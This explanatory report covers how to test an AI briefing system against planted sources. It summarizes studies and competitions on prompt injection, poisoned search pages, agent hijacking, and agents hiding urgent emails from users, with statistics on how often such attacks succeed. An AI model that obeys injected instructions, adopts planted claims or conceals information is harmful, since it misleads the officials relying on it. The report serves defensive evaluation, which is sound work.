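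Adding almost any text to a document can change a borderline answer, so the unaltered copy should contain a harmless passage of about the same length, in the same place, as the false passage in the altered copy. If the team also wants to test hidden instructions, it should test them separately from planted claims, unlike Gibney, who combined the two in one email.

### Paired runs and four scores

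In each pair of runs, the team gives the system the same request, model, settings and sources, except that one source is altered in one of the two runs. The team decides in advance what counts as adoption, and the people who grade the notes do not know which version they are reading. Suppose that the team does this 100 times. None of the clean notes contains the planted conclusion, and the altered runs produce these invented results:

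| Score | What the team counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | The model received the altered source | 60 of 100 |
| Citation | The note cited it | 25 of 100 |
| Adoption | The note stated the planted conclusion as its own | 12 of 100 |
| Detection | An official caught the adopted conclusion | 3 of 12 |

The separate scores help the department decide what to fix. The system adopted the conclusion in a fifth of the runs in which the model received the altered source, so better filtering of search results and a model less likely to accept a source's claims could both help. A note may cite a paper to reject it, so a citation alone is not a failure. A note that adopts the conclusion without citing its source is worse for the minister than one that cites it, because her staff would have no source to check.

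To measure detection, the team gives officials a mix of clean and altered notes under the usual deadline. It also counts false alarms, because an official who objected to every note would catch all 12 adopted conclusions without distinguishing altered notes from clean ones. Twelve adopted conclusions are also too few to estimate the staff's detection rate precisely, since catching three of 12 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 53%.

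Some slants are harder to count because they also appear in clean notes. Suppose the team tests whether a planted paper makes the system more likely to recommend settling, and the system recommends it in 30 of the 100 clean notes and 42 of the 100 altered ones, switching to settling in 18 pairs and away from it in six. If the planted paper had no effect, switches in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as 18 to six would occur only about 2% of the time. The planted paper probably had an effect, but the team should report it as a rise of 12 percentage points, not as a success rate of 42%.

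### What 12 out of 100 means

Another 100 pairs would probably not produce exactly 12 adoptions. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the true rate, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of a test. One standard version, the Wilson interval, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where *p* is the observed share (0.12), *n* is the number of pairs (100) and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is roughly 7% to 20%. A department that had decided to accept no more than 10% could not say whether its system had passed.

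If none of the notes from 100 runs adopts the conclusion, the true rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, the chance of 100 runs without a single adoption is 0.97<sup>100</sup>, or about 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives an approximate upper limit on the rate, so the team would need about 300 runs without an adoption to bring that limit down to 1%. An outsider who can send a different email every morning would care about a 3% chance, though one who can send only a single email might not.

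These calculations assume that the pairs are independent. If the team instead runs ten questions ten times each, the repeated runs will resemble one another. Suppose the correlation between runs of the same question is 0.5, halfway between unrelated and identical. The 100 runs then contain about as much information as 18 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 4% to 34%. New questions therefore add more information than repeats. Even a narrow interval applies only to the kinds of requests and altered sources that the team chose, and a real adversary would choose others.

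### SafeSearch

SafeSearch is the public exercise closest to this design. Dong and colleagues used an AI model to write 300 test cases, 60 for each of five risks: misinformation, bias, advertising, harmful output and indirect prompt injection. Each case paired an ordinary question with one unreliable web page. The researchers added that page to the real results of the agent's first search, which returned five pages by default. An AI judge then assessed whether the agent's answer did the intended harm, and people agreed with the judge more than 95% of the time.

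The tests covered 17 language models, with three runs per case. In the simplest setup, where the model receives one set of search results and answers, the bad page succeeded 63.1% of the time on average (72.9% for misinformation and 55.3% for injected instructions). The most resistant model in that setup followed only 5.0% of the injections but repeated the misinformation in 35.6% of runs. A department that tested that model only with injected instructions would be far too confident in its resistance to misinformation.

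Models gave the harmful answer less often when they could search again. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, gave it 90.5% of the time in the simplest setup, 77.8% when it could choose to search again, and 57.4% in a deep-research agent. Much of the benefit seems to come from the amount of searching. In a separate comparison, GPT-4.1-mini was allowed up to nine searches and gave the harmful answer 74.3% of the time when it could stop early, but 36.7% when the researchers made it use all nine. The lowest rate in the main test was 4.6%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with optional searches.

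Telling the agent that some websites might be unreliable made little difference. Having another model filter the search results roughly halved the attack's success rate, although the filter caught only 44.2% of the bad pages. The problem would not have shown up in reader satisfaction. In the setup with optional searches, an AI grader scored the answers 92.2 out of 100 for apparent helpfulness with the bad page present and 91.4 without it.

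The rates are higher than they would be for randomly chosen bad pages, because Dong and colleagues kept a case only if a small baseline model gave the harmful answer with the bad page but not without it. This sensibly removes cases that could never work, and a department should do something similar, but it also selects pages that have already worked on one model. The researchers warn against treating the rates as estimates of how often deployed systems fail. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

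### An email challenge with 461,640 attempts

Dong and colleagues fixed each bad page in advance, but a real outsider could revise it after a failure. The organizers of LLMail-Inject, a public challenge led by Microsoft researchers, invited people to revise their attacks after failures. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports that 839 participants made 461,640 attempts over two phases. They wrote emails to a simulated assistant and tried to make it send an unauthorized message. They knew which defenses were in place and found out which stages each attempt had passed.

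The organizers scored each stage separately. In the first phase, the system retrieved the hostile email in 362,000 of about 371,000 attempts, and 180,000 of those emails went undetected. The assistant then tried to send a message in 7,200 cases and got both the address and the content right in about 3,000, less than 1% of all attempts. Among the 183,000 emails that the defenses detected, the assistant would have sent the right message 21,400 times. Abdelnabi and colleagues conclude that participants faced a trade-off between avoiding detection and controlling the assistant.

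Fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded, but participants could try as often as they liked. In the scenario that involved stealing a budget figure, 60% of the teams that attacked GPT-4o-mini eventually got past a commercial-grade text classifier, and 32% got past another language model acting as a judge. When the organizers combined all the defenses, 17% of teams still succeeded. Averaged over the scenarios, successful teams failed 89 times before beating the classifier and 506 times before beating the judge. A department should therefore report how many testers succeeded and how long they took, as well as the share of attempts that worked.

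The organizers then strengthened the defenses and ran a second phase, in which nobody beat all of them combined on GPT-4o-mini. They had changed several defenses at once and dropped two of the four scenarios, so the result does not show which change helped.

In three of the four scenarios, the assistant did much the same job as a briefing system. The user asked for a summary of recent emails, or for information on a project, and the assistant read up to ten messages to answer. The organizers scored only the message the assistant sent, so an email that ruined the summary but triggered no message counted as a failed attack.

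### Government tests and public competitions

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has studied how to make such tests more realistic. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes tests of an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in simulated workplaces. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model on one set of tasks and tested them on tasks not used in development. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

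CAISI also picked five tasks an attacker might want the agent to perform and tried each attack 25 times. The average success rate was 57% for a single attempt and 80% for at least one success in 25 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded, so some tasks must have been much harder than others. CAISI recommends reporting each task separately because the damage also varies. Its tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing and deleting files, and none required the agent to reach a false conclusion.

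Public competitions have produced far more attempts. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, Zou, Lin and colleagues collected 1.8 million attacks on agents running 22 models and documented more than 60,000 violations of the agents' rules, roughly one for every 30 attacks. The summary of Zou's talk on the same results, *Current State of AI Agent Security*, gives a success rate of 100%. That figure can be true only if it means that somebody eventually broke every agent, so it is a poor guide to how often an ordinary attack works.

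The security company Gray Swan ran a later competition focused on indirect injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 271,588 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even against Opus 4.5, participants succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios they tried. Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, so the researchers treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

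The published intervals for these rates are very narrow. For agents that used software tools, the rate was 4.82%, with a 95% interval of 4.68% to 4.96%. This is about as wide as the interval would be if the attempts were independent. But participants reused what worked, and a few skilled people influenced the results disproportionately, so the real uncertainty must be larger.

This competition came closer to testing briefings than the others because a successful attack usually had to leave no sign in the agent's final answer. In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker had to make it mark a message about a critical deadline as read and omit it from the summary. A minister's office should worry about that sort of omission. But only two of the 41 scenarios depended entirely on what the agent wrote. In the other 39, the attacker had to make the agent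 take a harmful action.

| Exercise | What counted as success | Did it score a slanted answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | An answer that did the intended harm | Yes, including misinformation and bias |
| Abdelnabi and colleagues | An unauthorized email, in one scenario with stolen data | No |
| CAISI | An unwanted action, including data theft | No |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Usually a harmful action hidden from the user | Partly, where the answer had to conceal or mislead |

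Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model from the developer Reflection AI, lists rounds in late 2025 and through August 2026 and describes their targets as data theft, data destruction, compromised systems and unintended payments. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the largest round so far opened in October with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Gray Swan runs its tests in simulated environments and monitors the agents for signs of escape. A person must supervise each agent, and Gray Swan bars anyone caught ignoring a misbehaving agent. A department could copy those rules without offering prizes.

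### Why a good result goes out of date

A fixed set of tests is useful for comparing two versions of a system, but it understates what an adversary can do if he can study the system and adjust. CAISI's jump from 11% to 81% is the clearest example, since only the attacks improved. Similarly, GPT-5 had failed at most 0.2% of the time on several standard tests of agents, but it failed 22.8% of the time when Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed emails from their LLMail-Inject challenge. The failure rate of Meta's SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist injection, was less than 5% on earlier tests and 32% on the replayed emails.

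A red-team test set that covers only familiar attacks can miss planted material that contains no instructions. In 3,520 paired research runs, Luo and colleagues tried to make an agent name a chosen option as its top pick. Prompt injection and ordinary generative engine optimization barely worked. Pages that contained no instructions but introduced an invented measure for comparing the options succeeded in 16% to 28% of reports. A department that tested only the first two methods would have concluded that its system was nearly safe.

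After a change of model, an old test result can overstate or understate the risk. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 attacks that had worked on at least one model, 45% succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against the newer Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model is probably more robust, but nobody had written any of those attacks for it. Settings also affect results. The same attacks succeeded against Kimi K2, a Chinese model, 30% of the time with its reasoning mode on and 35% with it off.

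A briefing system needs retesting when its sources change, even if the model stays the same. A new data feed lets more people insert content, and a new search tool changes which documents the model receives. In SafeSearch, attacks using a bad page succeeded more often when the agent received fewer search results, so a department that shortened the list to save money could make its system more vulnerable.

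The department should therefore rerun its fixed tests after every such change, and on a regular schedule in case the supplier updates something without saying so. Each time, people who know the current defenses should also write new tests, and the department should hold some questions back so that nobody can tune the system to them. Results from the new tests will not be strictly comparable with the old ones. In LLMail-Inject, the original text classifier caught 60% of the first phase's working attacks and 43% of the second's, because the attackers had improved.

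### What the official guidance covers

Security guidance more often warns of slanted conclusions than explains how to test for them. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a US research nonprofit's catalog of ways to attack AI systems, separates the theft of information from "impact," which includes business processes that look normal but have been changed to suit an adversary. A slanted briefing note for a minister fits that description well.

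Several of the catalog's entries apply directly. MITRE's *RAG Poisoning* and *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* both cover false or misleading information as well as hidden instructions. *Retrieval Content Crafting* covers content written to be retrieved by a system and to influence its user, with or without an injection. Other entries would not help with this test, such as *RAG Credential Harvesting*, which concerns stolen passwords and other login details. A team can use the catalog to check that it hasn't forgotten a kind of attack, but these entries don't include a sample size, scoring rule or acceptable failure rate.

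OWASP gives more help with procedure. Its testing guide recommends confirming that each control works under normal conditions before attacking it, since otherwise a team cannot tell a control that failed under attack from one that never worked. It also recommends testing retrieval separately, and testing single messages separately from longer exchanges. This advice also applies to planted claims, though the guide emphasizes injection. OWASP's *AI Red Teaming* describes tracing an injection from a retrieval component to a harmful action further along. For a briefing system, the team would have to trace it to a sentence in the note instead. OWASP has also published a red-teaming manual with an eight-phase method for testing security, safety and robustness.

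Government advice is strongest on harmful actions by AI agents. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* gives stolen data and malicious software as its examples of harm. A NIST request for information in the Federal Register (2026) mentions giving agents as few powers as possible and training models to rank instructions, but neither measure stops a planted claim. The signatures and logs described in the national cyber agencies' joint guidance on data security would help a red team keep its test copy intact and prove which file it had altered, but the guidance does not provide a method for testing conclusions.

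Dekens (2026), a practitioner of open-source intelligence (the study of publicly available material), gives the advice that most directly addresses slanted analysis. In *When the Source Attacks Back*, Dekens tells analysts to treat every source as untrusted and to ask what it "wants" their AI to do. Dekens worries less about obvious failures than about a tidy summary that omits a name, buries a contradiction or presents an unverified claim as fact, and then leads a team to pursue the wrong person for days. The article does not measure how often this happens.

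It includes an exercise with three safe training files: a web page, a PDF and a spreadsheet. Each contains hard-to-spot text that resembles an instruction. Trainees preserve the files, find the text and show how it affects an AI-assisted analysis. The trade department could use the exercise almost unchanged to train officials to look for hidden instructions. To train them to spot planted claims, it would need to add a fourth file with no hidden text, such as an ordinary-looking trade paper with one false figure.
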